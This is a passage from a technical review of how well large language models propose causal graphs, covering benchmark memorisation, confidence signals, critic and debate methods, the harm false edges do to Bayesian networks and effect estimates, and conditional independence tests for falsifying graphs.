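These error rates could be too low, because a language model may have seen the reference graph during training. *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2024) tests for this by giving a model only the title of the paper that introduced a network, with a web address if there was one, and asking it to list the variables and then the edges. The list is evidence that the model saw the graph only if it closely matches the real one, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also produced variables for two invented paper titles.

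In the later benchmark, Babakov and colleagues flagged a graph as memorised if the model listed a number of variables within 15 per cent of the true number and named more than 85 per cent of the real ones. GPT-4o met both criteria on three graphs: Cancer, AsiaM and Alarm. It reproduced all four edges of Cancer. For Alarm, which has 37 variables, it named nearly all the variables but got most of the structure wrong. Memorisation made a large difference on small graphs. In the ordinary test, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.06 per reference edge on the two small flagged graphs and 0.80 on the other small ones. It did worse on Alarm than on unflagged graphs of similar size.

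Kumar and colleagues ran the same test on their 12 models and six graphs. It flagged five models, all on AsiaM, and Llama-3.3-70B reproduced that graph to within one edit. AsiaM is the only graph on which the larger models did better than a graph with no edges, and it was probably in the training data of most of them.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave a model a benchmark's name and variables and asked for the edges. The answers were perfect for three small networks, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, and had F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.49 for three larger ones. The perfect answers could reflect general knowledge rather than memorisation, since anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer could draw much of the Cancer graph. But the same prompt scored zero on four graphs from recent papers, although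 breadth-first questions scored as high as 0.60 on one of them. The answers to this prompt therefore seem to rely more on memory than on judgement.

With breadth-first questions, the F1 was 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a recent 11-variable graph about Alzheimer's disease. It was 0.05 on the largest recent graph, which has 63 variables and covers complications of COVID-19. The drop is probably not due to memorisation alone, because the recent graphs also cover more specialised subjects.

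Renaming the variables does only a little to stop a model from recognising a network. Kitson and Constantinou replaced names such as "asia" with neutral ones such as "endemic_travel", then asked Claude Opus 4.5 how recognisable each network still was. It rated the Alarm network 9 out of 10, partly because of the number of variables. Another Claude model had access to the reference graph when it wrote the new names and descriptions, so they may contain some hints about the structure.

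Errors in the reference graphs could make the measured error rates too high. For the Alzheimer's graph, five experts each drew a graph, and the final version kept the edges that at least two of them had drawn. Srivastava and colleagues report substantial disagreement among the five. If a model proposes an edge that only one expert drew, the benchmark counts it as false, though that expert may have been right.

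Some benchmarks also have variable names that nobody could interpret without the original paper, so errors on them are weak evidence of what a model knows about causes. Barley, a network about growing barley for beer, has five variables with names such as "ngodnt" and "ngodnn". Babakov and colleagues found that a language model took all five to mean the nitrogen content of the soil, and they left the network out of their comparison.

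None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Kitson and Constantinou chose cheaper models because they needed many responses, Babakov and colleagues used GPT-4o and two Llama models, and Srivastava and colleagues mainly used versions of GPT-4. Stronger models may well have lower error rates. In the comparison by size, larger models improved most over smaller ones on AsiaM and COVID, whose variables are familiar, and hardly at all on the technical networks, which suggests that the gains will be uneven.

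### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Low precision would matter less if the models gave low confidence to their false edges. Kumar and colleagues asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 with every answer. Among the false edges with a readable score, 85 per cent of the reversed ones, 81 per cent of the indirect ones and 78 per cent of the others had a confidence of at least 80. Discarding every edge below 80 would therefore leave about four-fifths of these false edges in place.

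They compared this with three other signals: the probability that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" as it answers, how many of the five prompts led to the same answer, and how many models gave the same answer to one prompt. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

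| Signal | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.358 | 0.448 |
| Token probability | 0.611 | 0.582 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.661 | 0.772 |
| Agreement across models | 0.692 | 0.704 |

Stated confidence scored worse than chance, but this is probably partly an artefact of the scoring. Three of the prompts ask for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B", whichever answer it gives. The reply "No, 5%" may well mean that an edge is very unlikely, but the scoring treats it as 5 per cent confidence in the answer no. The results for Coal Gasifier support this explanation. With names alone, Llama-3.3-70B found none of the graph's 39 edges, and answering no to every pair would be right 97 per cent of the time. The gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was also about 97 percentage points, so its stated confidences must have been close to zero.

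This problem doesn't affect the figures for false edges, because "Yes, 90%" means the same on either reading. So stated confidence is still a poor way to find false edges.

Token probabilities were not much better, since they were often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried the usual correction, which makes all the probabilities less extreme by a common factor. This can bring the average confidence closer to the average accuracy, but it hardly changes the ranking of the answers, which an analyst needs to choose edges.

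### Agreement, and why models can agree on an error

Agreement was the best of the four signals. With the larger models, Kumar and colleagues kept only the edges that at least four of the five prompts supported, a threshold of 0.8. This filter removed 45 per cent of the proposed edges and raised average precision from 0.250 to 0.331. F1 fell slightly, from 0.314 to 0.310, because the filter also removed some true edges. If the averages are typical, it removed about a quarter of the true edges the models had found, and two-thirds of the remaining edges were false.

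The advantage of agreement over the other signals was not statistically significant, but with only six graphs it could not have been. The smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.031, which rises to 0.19 after correcting for six comparisons. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence against agreement, and settling the question would require more graphs.

The value of agreement between models depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each accept 40 per cent of indirect pairs. If their errors were independent, all five would accept the same indirect pair only about 1 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimity would remove nearly all of these false edges. If they all accepted the same 40 per cent, it would remove none.

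Models are likely to share errors because most large ones learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and articles. If these texts hardly ever compare towns with the same winter temperature, every model trained on them is prone to propose A → F. Repeating the question with another prompt or another model does not add the missing comparison.

Kumar and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that models often make the same errors, though the study did not measure this directly. The larger models were right on 79 per cent of questions individually and on 82 per cent by majority vote. A majority vote of five equally accurate models with independent errors would be right on about 94 per cent. Similar training text is one possible explanation for the shortfall. The models also answered the same questionably worded prompts, and where a reference graph leaves out a real influence, all the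 models that identified it would be marked wrong.

### A second model as critic or arbiter

An alternative to counting votes is to have a model criticise the proposed graph, and the simplest choice is the model that proposed it. Babakov and colleagues had GPT-4o review its own edges and delete the wrong ones, which lowered the number of false edges per reference edge from 0.33 to 0.31. They also tried a vote among three "experts", which were the same model given different professional profiles but no new information, and this gave 0.41. Neither method differed significantly from a single question in overall distance.

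In *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide the work among three roles. A decider proposes the edges among three variables, a critic looks for faults, and an arbiter settles any disagreement. The language model then removes edges that an indirect path already explains, and a program breaks any cycles by deleting the edges with the least support. The step that removes redundant edges targets the error in A → F.

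| Network | F1, plain prompt | F1, three roles | Distance, plain prompt | Distance, three roles | Distance, empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.72 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 4 |
| Alarm | 0.24 | 0.25 | 133.2 | 92.8 | 46 |
| Hailfinder | 0.11 | 0.14 | 103.2 | 245.2 | 66 |

The perfect score was on Cancer, a five-variable graph that models are known to have memorised. On Alarm, the method shortened the distance by about 30 per cent with little change in F1. On Hailfinder, a weather network with 56 variables, it more than doubled the distance. Cai and colleagues argue that the plain prompt's shorter distance there is misleading because that prompt left about 22 variables with no edges. Leaving variables unconnected is a defect, but connecting them with false edges does not fix it.

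*A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery* (Sng, Zhang and Mueller, 2024) describes a debate between two models, with a third as arbiter, and reports that it reduced hallucinations substantially. For each of the 18 edges in a graph about life expectancy, a model gave ten ratings, some of general statements ("changing A causes a change in B") and some of specific ones ("higher A causes lower B"). The paper counts a hallucination when the general and specific ratings led to different conclusions, which is not the same as a false edge.

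By this measure, six models contradicted themselves in half of all cases, and on one edge all six did. The rate fell to 14 per cent when the models could consult a text that stated each edge of the graph as a fact. Sng and colleagues had written that text from the graph under review, as a stand-in for the truth. The drop therefore shows that models become more consistent when they have something to repeat, but not that they become more accurate. A model that always rated altitude as a strong direct cause of fuel use would never contradict itself, even if that rating were wrong.

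The positions in the debate were also too narrow to expose many false edges. To guarantee a disagreement, Sng and colleagues had one debater argue that A strongly affects B and the other that B strongly affects A, an arrangement they would drop in practice. For road ice and fuel use, one model would argue that ice makes people burn more fuel and the other that burning fuel causes road ice. The arbiter could still give both claims a low rating, but neither debater would have any reason to mention that winter temperature could affect both.

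## What false edges do to a Bayesian network

If A → F and I → F stay in the graph proposed for the towns, fuel use has three parents instead of one. When every variable has two values, each additional parent doubles the number of rows in the probability table for fuel use, so three parents give 8 rows instead of 2, and five would give 32. The number of towns stays at 400, so the average number of towns per row falls from 200 with one parent to 50 with three and 12.5 with five.

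The estimates become noisier as the number of towns in each row falls. About 70 per cent of towns with cold winters have high fuel use. The standard error of that estimate is 3 percentage points with 200 towns and 13 with 12 towns. Suppose fuel use has five parents in the network, only temperature affects it, and the towns are spread evenly over the rows. Sixteen rows then describe cold winters, with about 12 towns in each. In about two of those rows, by chance alone, no more than half the towns will have high fuel use, so the network's estimates for such towns will wrongly make high fuel use no more likely than low.

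Parents that correlate with each other make this worse, because they leave some rows nearly empty. In the 8-row table of the proposed graph, about 90 towns are high, cold and icy, but only about 25 are high, mild and icy. With more parents, some rows have no towns, so the probability is zero divided by zero. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this can happen even for combinations that are possible under the network. Software has to fill the gap. The method in *KG-SoftMAP* (2026), for example, gives every outcome the same probability, which for fuel use would be 50 per cent however cold the winter. Experts can supply some of the missing numbers, but Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, point out that there are usually too many for even data and experts together to supply.

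Too little data can make a network's probability tables inaccurate even when all its edges are correct. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took 80 published networks, kept their structure and re-estimated the tables from small samples. With very few cases, the tables were about as bad as random numbers, and worse than tables that gave every outcome equal probability. False edges add to this problem because each surplus parent spreads the same cases over more rows, leaving fewer cases to estimate each row.

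### Independences that disappear

The independences implied by a graph reduce how many numbers are needed to specify the joint distribution. If each of the four variables in the towns example has two values, a single table for all of them needs 15 numbers, while the true graph needs 7. The two surplus edges in the proposed graph raise that to 13, which removes most of the reduction.

Of the three independences that the true graph implies, the proposed graph keeps only the one between altitude and road ice given temperature. It can still represent a world in which altitude makes no difference to fuel use at a given temperature, but only if the matching rows of the table are equal, and estimated rows hardly ever are. Someone who asks the network to compare high and low towns with cold winters will therefore get a difference that is mostly noise. (A small part of it is real if the records list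 winters only as cold or mild.)

### When a learning program has to keep a false edge

A false edge can also change the rest of the graph when an analyst gives proposed edges to a program that learns structure from data and requires it to keep them. Many such programs search for the DAG with the highest score, such as the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes each additional parameter. In *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2023) worked out what the program does with a wrong edge that it must keep.

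Their theory assumes ample data, faithfulness to a DAG over the recorded variables (which rules out hidden common causes), and a program that finds the best-scoring graph. It also assumes that adding an arrow from X to Y raises the score if X still carries information about Y given Y's current parents, and lowers it otherwise.

Under these assumptions, requiring an indirect edge adds no other edges. A program that must keep A → F returns the true towns graph plus A → F, or a Markov equivalent graph, because any further edge would lower the score by joining two variables that are already independent given the parents. The same holds for pairs in which neither variable causes the other. Chen and colleagues call all such pairs irrelevant, so their result also covers common-cause edges such as I → F.

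Reversed edges are worse. Suppose the program must keep F → M, which is the wrong way round, and A → M, which is correct. Both arrows point into temperature, making it a collider, so the graph implies that altitude and fuel use are unrelated across all towns. But they correlate at 0.33. With the other two arrows fixed, the program can account for this correlation only by joining altitude and fuel use directly. Doing so raises the score, so the program adds an edge that is neither required nor in the true graph.

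This argument depends on the correct edge, A → M. Without it, the program could reverse that edge too and return F → M → A, which is Markov equivalent to the true chain and needs no extra edge. The proof therefore requires that a variable at one end of the reversed edge keep one of its true parents. If neither does, the error leads to more wrongly directed edges. *CauTion* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that finds undirected edges from data and asks a language model only to orient them. One wrong answer can force a cascade of others. In the towns, the answer F → M would force M → A, because A → M would create a collider that the data rule out.

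When the true arrows form a collider, reversing other arrows does not help. Average house size and winter temperature both affect fuel use. They are unrelated overall but dependent among towns that burn the same amount of fuel. If F → M has to stay, no graph over these three variables can reproduce that pattern without an edge between house size and temperature, so the program adds a false edge there.

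In both cases, the three variables form a triangle. Chen and colleagues call this a quasi-circle, meaning two directed paths that share only their start and end. In the first case, if the program draws the new edge as A → F, the paths are A → M and A → F → M. Reversing one of the two paths would create a cycle.

In a test of the theory on random graphs with 20 variables and 20 edges, the graphs learned without any forced edges were at an average distance of 10.0 from the true graphs and had an average of 4.7 surplus edges.

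| Kind of forced edge | Distance, one forced | Distance, six forced | Surplus edges, six forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 13.7 | 27.9 | 16.4 |
| Backwards along a chain (such as F → A) | 13.9 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| Indirect | 10.5 | 12.9 | 8.9 |
| Irrelevant or common-cause | 12.4 | 18.7 | 12.0 |

A reversed edge joins a pair that is connected, so it does not count as surplus. The program itself must therefore have added the roughly 12 additional surplus edges in the first row. Six indirect edges raised the distance by only 2.9, partly because they helped the program orient other edges correctly. Six irrelevant edges raised it by 8.7, which is more harm than the theory allows, probably because the data were limited and the search was imperfect.

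### Using quasi-circles to find wrong edges

Chen and colleagues turn this into a detection procedure. After the program has learned a graph, the procedure flags every supplied edge in a three-variable quasi-circle. It reverses the flagged edges, runs the program again, and discards any reversed edge that is still in a quasi-circle. It repeats these steps until no flagged edges remain or a set number of rounds has passed.

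They tried the procedure on four benchmark networks, with up to four right and four wrong edges drawn at random. They report that it removes about 60 per cent of the wrong edges and keeps 90 per cent of the right ones. Averaging their detailed results gives 54 and 90 per cent, and the share of wrong edges removed ranged from 37 per cent in one setting on Child to 70 per cent in one on Asia. On Alarm, the learned graph had a distance of 30.9 when four wrong edges and no right ones were supplied. The procedure reduced this to 22.9, about the same as with no supplied edges. When all four edges were right, the procedure made the graph slightly worse, raising the distance from 19.4 to 20.6.

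These results may not carry over to edges from a language model, whose mistakes are not random. Most of the false edges that Kitson and Constantinou found were indirect or common-cause edges, and few were reversed. Indirect and common-cause edges often close triangles, and then the procedure can't identify which side is wrong. In the graph proposed for the towns, A → F closes a triangle with A → M and M → F, and I → F closes one with M → I and M → F. If the program must keep all five edges, the procedure flags all five, reverses them, finds the same triangles and discards all five edges. The program could then learn the graph from the data alone, which would work well with this many towns. But Chen and colleagues also describe barring discarded pairs from the graph, which would lose the three true edges. *Continuous Structure Constraint Integration for Robust Causal Discovery* (Chen, Ban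 and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method from the same group in which the data can outweigh a supplied edge.

### Wrong adjustments and wrong effects

People often draw a causal graph to estimate an effect, such as how much fuel use would change if a town stood higher up. They use the graph to choose which variables to adjust for, meaning which to hold fixed in the comparison. Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, give the usual two conditions for a valid adjustment set. It must leave out every variable on a causal path from the treatment to the outcome, along with the descendants of those variables, and it must block every non-causal path between the treatment and the outcome. They warn that if the graph is wrong, the set may be invalid without the user realising.

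In the true towns graph, altitude has no parents, so no adjustment is necessary. The estimated effect of altitude on fuel use is simply their correlation, 0.33 in units of standard deviations, close to the true value of 0.30. Now suppose the model had proposed M → A instead of A → M. Temperature would then look like a common cause of altitude and fuel use, and the analyst would adjust for it:

(0.33 − (−0.50) × (−0.60)) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

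Reversing one arrow has removed nearly the whole estimated effect. Temperature is a mediator, a variable through which the effect runs, and *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) explains that adjusting for a mediator leaves out changes that the treatment causes. The figure of 0.04 would be a good answer if the question were what effect altitude has when temperature stays the same.

Adjusting for a collider can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose fuel use correlates at 0.40 with house size and −0.60 with temperature, while house size and temperature are uncorrelated. If a proposed graph wrongly shows fuel use as the cause of both, an analyst estimating the effect of temperature on house size would adjust for fuel use and get 0.24 / 0.64 = 0.38, although the true effect is zero.

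Surplus edges do much less damage here, provided the true arrows point the right way. Vashishtha and colleagues show that, without hidden common causes, adjusting for everything that comes before the treatment in the causal order is always valid. A DAG that contains every true edge has a correct order, however many false edges it also contains. For example, someone who believes I → F and wants to know whether clearing the ice would save fuel will adjust for temperature and get an estimate of (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.75 = 0. The structural Hamming distance is a poor guide to this kind of harm. In simulations with six variables, Vashishtha and colleagues found graphs with a correct order at distances of up to 14, whereas the single reversal that ruined the altitude estimate has a distance of 1.

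Surplus edges can still make an estimate less precise. Adjusting for altitude when estimating the effect of temperature on fuel use changes the result only from −0.60 to −0.58, but increases its standard error by about 15 per cent. The loss can be larger when a hidden common cause means the analyst can only put bounds on an effect. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two variables that influence the outcome only through the treatment, a restriction that helps narrow the bounds. With the true graph, the outermost bounds were 0.01 and 0.41. Adding false edges from both variables directly to the outcome widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider bounds still enclose the correct ones, but they no longer show whether the effect is positive.

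Hidden common causes also remove the guarantee that extra edges are harmless. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) shows that adjusting for every variable that precedes the treatment can then give invalid estimates, because some of those variables may be colliders.

False edges do far less harm to ordinary prediction. Temperature alone explains 36.0 per cent of the variation in fuel use among the 400 towns, and adding altitude as a second parent raises this to 36.1 per cent. The surplus parent gets almost no weight when there is enough data, but with less data the noisy estimate of its weight makes predictions for new towns somewhat less accurate. Even the reversed edge M → A does not change predictions, because the graph that contains it is Markov equivalent to the true one.

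The model that fits the data best can even adjust for the wrong variables. Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure. One recorded variable, a collider, did not influence the dose or the pressure but shared a hidden cause with each. Of the sets of adjustment variables they compared, the one that included the collider fitted the data best, but it implied that the drug raises blood pressure.

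## Testing the independences the whole graph implies

A graph can lead to wrong adjustments and still fit the data well, so analysts also need to check the arrows themselves. One way is to list the independences that the graph implies and test whether they hold in the data. If one fails, the graph may be missing an edge, or a common cause may be unmeasured. This test does not catch surplus edges, the main fault of graphs from language models, because each added edge leaves one fewer pair of variables to test.

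People seldom run the check even on graphs they have drawn themselves. Ankan and Textor (2022), in *A Simple Unified Approach to Testing High-Dimensional Conditional Independences*, cite a review of health research that found hundreds of papers with causal graphs, none of which tested its graph against the dataset.

### The procedure, and what it lets through

The analyst derives the list of tests from the Markov condition. For each variable, the analyst lists a test of independence from every non-descendant that is not a parent, conditional on the variable's parents. This gives at least one test for each pair of variables without an edge. The analyst then chooses a conditional independence test that suits the data, runs it on the whole list and counts the failures, meaning the pairs that turn out to be dependent.

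For the true towns graph, this gives three tests, one for each pair among altitude, fuel use and road ice, always given temperature. If the variables are roughly bell-shaped, the usual choice is partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after subtracting what a third predicts about each. For altitude and fuel use given temperature it is

(0.33 − (−0.50) × (−0.60)) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.03 / 0.69 = 0.04

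With 400 towns, chance alone produces a partial correlation at least this far from zero about 39 per cent of the time, so the test does not reject the independence. The other two partial correlations are zero, so the true graph passes all three tests.

Only one of these tests, the one for altitude and road ice, applies to the proposed graph, so it passes as well. The table adds some other graphs for the same towns:

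| Graph | Edges | Independences to test | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Proposed graph | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Every pair joined | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| True graph without M → I | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| True graph with F → M in place of M → F | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, plus A → F | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Leaving out a true edge makes many of the independence tests fail. Reversing M → F makes only one fail, the test between altitude and fuel use, because the reversal turns temperature into a collider. Adding the false edge A → F as well removes that test, so the graph with both errors passes.

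Of the four kinds of false edge, then, only a reversed edge can cause a test to fail, and not every reversed edge does. *Robust causal inference using directed acyclic graphs* (Textor, van der Zander and colleagues, 2017) describes dagitty, an R package that runs this check, and applies it to a graph of bilirubin and blood pressure with 41 arrows. Thirty of the arrows point the same way in all 40 graphs of its Markov equivalence class, so reversing any one of them would change the independences to test, while reversing one of the other 11 might not.

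### What a failure can mean

In another example from Textor and colleagues, a graph about sports injuries implies 64 independences but lacks an arrow from team motivation to warm-up exercises. Three of the 64 fail, all between those two variables, so the missing arrow is easy to find.

A hidden common cause can produce the same failure. Suppose temperature affects both fuel use and road ice, but nobody recorded it, and someone proposed A → F and A → I. Under that graph, fuel use and road ice should be independent given altitude, but their partial correlation is 0.24, so the test fails. Adding an arrow between them would remove the failure, but the arrow would be false because temperature explains the remaining correlation.

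*Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* (2026) reports a case in which 46 of 51 implied independences failed. One failure was a partial correlation of 0.80 between fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Both measure blood sugar, so the lack of an arrow between them is unlikely to be the graph's mistake.

Measurement error can also make a true graph fail its tests. If the towns' records list each winter only as cold or mild, all three tests of the true graph fail, with partial correlations of about 0.17, 0.14 and 0.11. About three of 64 tests at the 5 per cent level should fail by chance, so Textor and colleagues recommend the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. Here the correction changes the p-values from 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.03 to roughly 0.002, 0.014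 and 0.03. The true graph still fails all three tests, because the dependences are real and come from the coarse temperature records.

The size of a dependence matters as well as its p-value. In the blood-sugar study, another implied independence failed with a partial correlation of −0.041 between blood pressure and waist size (p < 0.001). A correlation that small only reaches such a low p-value with more than 6,000 people. Among 400 people its p-value would have been about 0.4, like that for altitude and fuel use above. With enough data, nearly every graph fails somewhere, since few graphs are exactly right. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* (2026) sensibly reports each implied independence as an estimated effect with a 95 per cent confidence interval. For altitude and fuel use, the interval on the partial correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.14, so the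 data rule out a strong direct influence but not a weak one.

### Choosing a test

Partial correlation assumes linear relationships. If ice forms only below freezing and the relationship between fuel use and temperature also bends at some point, a linear adjustment leaves part of temperature's effect in both variables, and those remaining parts correlate.

A partial correlation test can go wrong even when the relationships are linear. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which two variables are independent given a third, but both vary more when the third is extreme. The few extreme cases dominate the correlation, so its standard deviation is about √3 times what the test assumes. In large samples, this raises the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5 per cent to about 26 per cent.

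Their generalised covariance measure avoids both problems. The analyst predicts each of the two variables from the conditioning variables, using any regression method, and multiplies the two prediction errors for each case. The test statistic is

T = √n × (mean of the products) / (standard deviation of the products)

and under independence it behaves like a standard normal variable, provided the regressions are good enough. They need not be very good. The main condition is that the product of their two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so one accurate regression can make up for a mediocre one.

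Because the statistic is an average, it misses dependences that cancel out. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, simulate two variables whose covariance is positive at some values of the conditioning variable and negative at others, with an average of zero. The unweighted statistic cannot detect this dependence, however large the sample. The town data could have the same problem if icy roads went with high fuel use in cold winters and low fuel use in mild ones. Giving different winters different weights can help.

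Kernel tests are more general. They compare prediction errors for many transformations of the variables at once, and check for dependence at particular values of the conditioning variable as well as on average. With suitable settings and enough data, they can detect dependence of any form. The generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of these tests, as He and colleagues show.

Kernel tests also raise more false alarms. They too rely on regressions, and if both regressions leave some influence of the conditioning variable in their residuals, the residuals correlate. In one simulation by He and colleagues, where the nominal false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, the actual rate was 21 per cent when the test checked for dependence along the same components of the conditioning variable that the regressions used, and 10 per cent when it checked along others. Adding data to the test without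 improving the regressions makes this worse, because a larger sample makes the correlation between the residuals easier to detect.

For categorical variables, the standard chi-square and G² tests split the cases into groups with identical values of the conditioning variables, test within each group and combine the results. This works well with a few large groups. Ankan and Textor show how it fails on US census data, where native country has 41 categories, education 16 and occupation 14. Testing whether native country and a two-level income variable are independent given education and occupation involves 224 groups with 40 degrees of freedom each, or 8,960 in total, but their sample had only 1,000 people. Such tests are strongly biased towards finding independence, and a standard learning program that used them connected almost none of the variables, though most pairs were clearly related.

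A bias towards finding independence makes a learning program leave out edges. The same bias helps a finished graph pass when its implied independences are tested. False edges add to the bias, because each extra parent enlarges the set of variables that the remaining tests must hold fixed, which weakens those tests. They also leave fewer independences to test.

Ankan and Textor propose a version of the covariance approach for categories. For ordered categories, the prediction error is the predicted probability of a category lower than the observed one minus that of a higher one. If a town had a predicted 70 per cent chance of high fuel use and did have high use, its error is 0.30. In simulations with 20 to 80 cases and up to five conditioning variables, the method's false-alarm rates were mostly closer to the nominal rates than those of the standard tests, especially with many conditioning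 variables.

### Why no test is valid for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that there is no general way to control false alarms when the conditioning variable is continuous. A comparison with ordinary independence helps explain why. To test whether fuel use and road ice are related at all, an analyst can shuffle the fuel figures among the 400 towns many times and see how large a correlation arises by chance. To test whether they are related given temperature, the analyst would have to shuffle only among towns with the same temperature, but no two towns have exactly the same temperature when it is measured precisely. The analyst therefore has to pool towns with similar temperatures and assume that they behave alike.

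Their theorem shows that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, it also has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting any dependence, however strong. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5 per cent of the time. Any useful test must therefore exceed its stated false-alarm rate for some distributions, whatever the sample size.

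He and colleagues illustrate the reason with the thirtieth decimal place of a number. Suppose that digit of a town's winter temperature influenced both fuel use and road ice. Given the exact temperature, the two would be independent, but in any real analysis they would look strongly dependent and temperature would look irrelevant. We can dismiss this possibility for towns because of what we know about winters, but the data can't rule it out. For any test and any dependence, the proof constructs a similar case in which conditional independence looks like that dependence.

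The theorem does not apply when the conditioning variable takes only a few values, because the analyst can then test within each group. But sorting the winters into cold and mild does not solve the problem, because it tests a different independence, which does not hold in the towns.

He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain the false alarms people get in practice. They show that if the analyst knew the exact average of each variable, and of its transformations, at every value of the conditioning variable, a valid and useful kernel test would exist. Those averages are hard to estimate, so the analyst needs to choose a regression method that suits the variables and check that it predicts well before trusting any test built on it.

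### How many failures are too many

At the tests' nominal error rate, about 5 per cent of the independences implied by a correct graph would be wrongly rejected. Eulig and colleagues simulated 400 observations from known graphs and found false-alarm rates of up to 20 per cent for the true graph in some settings, even after correcting for multiple testing. They therefore look for a baseline that is subject to the same errors.

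They keep the arrows of the graph where they are and shuffle the variable names. Each shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, with equally large sets of variables to hold fixed. The null hypothesis is that the original is itself a random draw of this kind, with its names placed no better than by chance. Two p-values come out of the comparison:

- p_LMC (for "local Markov condition") is the share of shuffled graphs with as few failures as the given graph, or fewer.
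- p_TPa is the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the given graph. If it is large, moving the names around often changes nothing that independence tests could detect.

At the 5 per cent level, a graph with p_TPa above 0.05 is too uninformative for this test to falsify. If p_TPa is 0.05 or less, the test falsifies the graph when p_LMC is above 0.05 and does not falsify it otherwise. A small p_LMC is therefore evidence for the graph, unlike in most tests of fit, where a small p-value is evidence against the model.

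Eulig and colleagues applied this to three real datasets with an accepted or at least plausible graph:

| Data | Variables | Edges | Observations | Independences that failed | p_LMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Delays in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

A rule that allowed at most 5 per cent of a graph's implied independences to fail would reject all three graphs. All three pass the permutation test, though the protein graph would fail it at the 1 per cent level. The car graph is the oddest case, since half its independences fail and yet hardly any shuffling does as well. The tests may be unreliable on such data, or the graph may be roughly right but incomplete, and the p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

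The method is of limited use with only four variables. In the towns example they can be shuffled in just 24 ways, so one can count them all. For the true graph, 6 of the 24 shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to it, and the same 6 have no failures, so both p-values are 0.25. For the proposed graph, 2 are equivalent and 6 have no failures, which gives a p_TPa of 0.08 and a p_LMC of 0.25. Neither graph is informative enough to falsify, and using p_LMC alone would lead one to reject both. The proposed graph has the lower p_TPa, so it is more informative than the true graph by this measure.

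The test does catch bad proposals on larger graphs. Eulig and colleagues imitated experts with partial knowledge by adding, removing and reversing edges in the true graph. On the real datasets, the test falsified these graphs once they had at least one error for every two true edges. On simulated data with a stricter threshold, falsifying them took three errors for every two true edges. But Eulig and colleagues kept the number of edges constant by removing one for every edge they added. Removed edges cause failures, while a graph that has every true edge and forty surplus ones has no failures except false alarms. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the test catches proposals whose main fault is too many edges.

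Eulig and colleagues warn that the independences an algorithm used to build a graph are not evidence for that graph. A language model that saw only variable names used no independences from the data, so every independence its graph implies can be used to test it.

### "Better than random" is a low standard

A graph that passes has only done better than random relabelling, so it may still contain many errors. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that the graph is the true one. Its tests need only one abnormal event, such as a sudden slowdown in one part of a cloud service, and rely on the principle that weak anomalies rarely cause strong ones. A graph is suspect if it shows a service with a slight delay as the only cause of an extreme delay elsewhere.

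Engineers often assume that the causal graph of a system of services is its map of which service calls which, with the arrows reversed. On data from an online pet shop, this graph passed the permutation test in every scenario. The stricter tests rejected it more often than chance would explain, and in heavy traffic they did so for almost every anomaly. On data from a physical light experiment whose causal structure is well understood, they rejected the accepted graph no more often than chance would explain.

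A test can also be too strict. Orchard and colleagues also tried rejecting every graph that was not Markov equivalent to one learned from the data, but this rejected nearly every graph in their simulations, including the true one. Their own tests require the analyst to know where the anomaly began, or at least how many places it could have begun in. These tests, too, miss surplus edges. If a variable already has all its true parents, adding one that doesn't influence it doesn't change its expected behaviour, so an anomaly looks no more unusual than before.

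### Too few shufflings

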